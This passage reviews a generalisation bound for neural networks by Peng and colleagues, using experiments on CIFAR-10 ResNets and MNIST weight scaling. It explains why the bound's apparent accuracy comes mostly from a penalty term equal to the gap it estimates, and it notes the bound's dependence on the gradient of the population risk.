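For each choice of settings, they trained six 18-layer residual networks, each on a separate sixth of the CIFAR-10 training set. Their bound followed the true generalisation gap as the batch size and step size changed, and was only a few per cent too high. An earlier bound moved in the wrong direction when the batch size changed.

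This accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because in the main experiments the bound consists mostly of the gap it is supposed to estimate. The bound's penalty equals the gap at the trained weights minus the gap at the auxiliary weights. A trade-off parameter of 10⁹ places the auxiliary weights almost exactly at the average over training sets. That average does not depend on any one training set, so its expected gap is zero, and the penalty is almost exactly the gap at the trained weights. Peng and colleagues report that this penalty makes up nearly all of the bound, and they estimate it with held-out data.

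The same point applies to their weight-scaling experiment, in which they trained two-layer networks on MNIST and then multiplied the weights by various factors. This changed the networks' confidence but not their classifications. The gap grew with larger weights, contrary to their expectation, probably because about 4% of the test images were misclassified and the loss on those images rose quickly. With a large trade-off parameter, the bound followed this rise. It also followed the gap when they counted only correctly classified test images, where the earlier bounds responded weakly or in the wrong direction. Curvature on the training set is the same in both cases, so it could not have distinguished them.

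Splitting the data and training several networks gives an estimate of how the weights vary. But the bound also depends on the gradient of the population risk, which cannot be computed from the training data. Peng and colleagues call this the bound's major limitation and note that it prevents a training method from using the bound to certify its own results.
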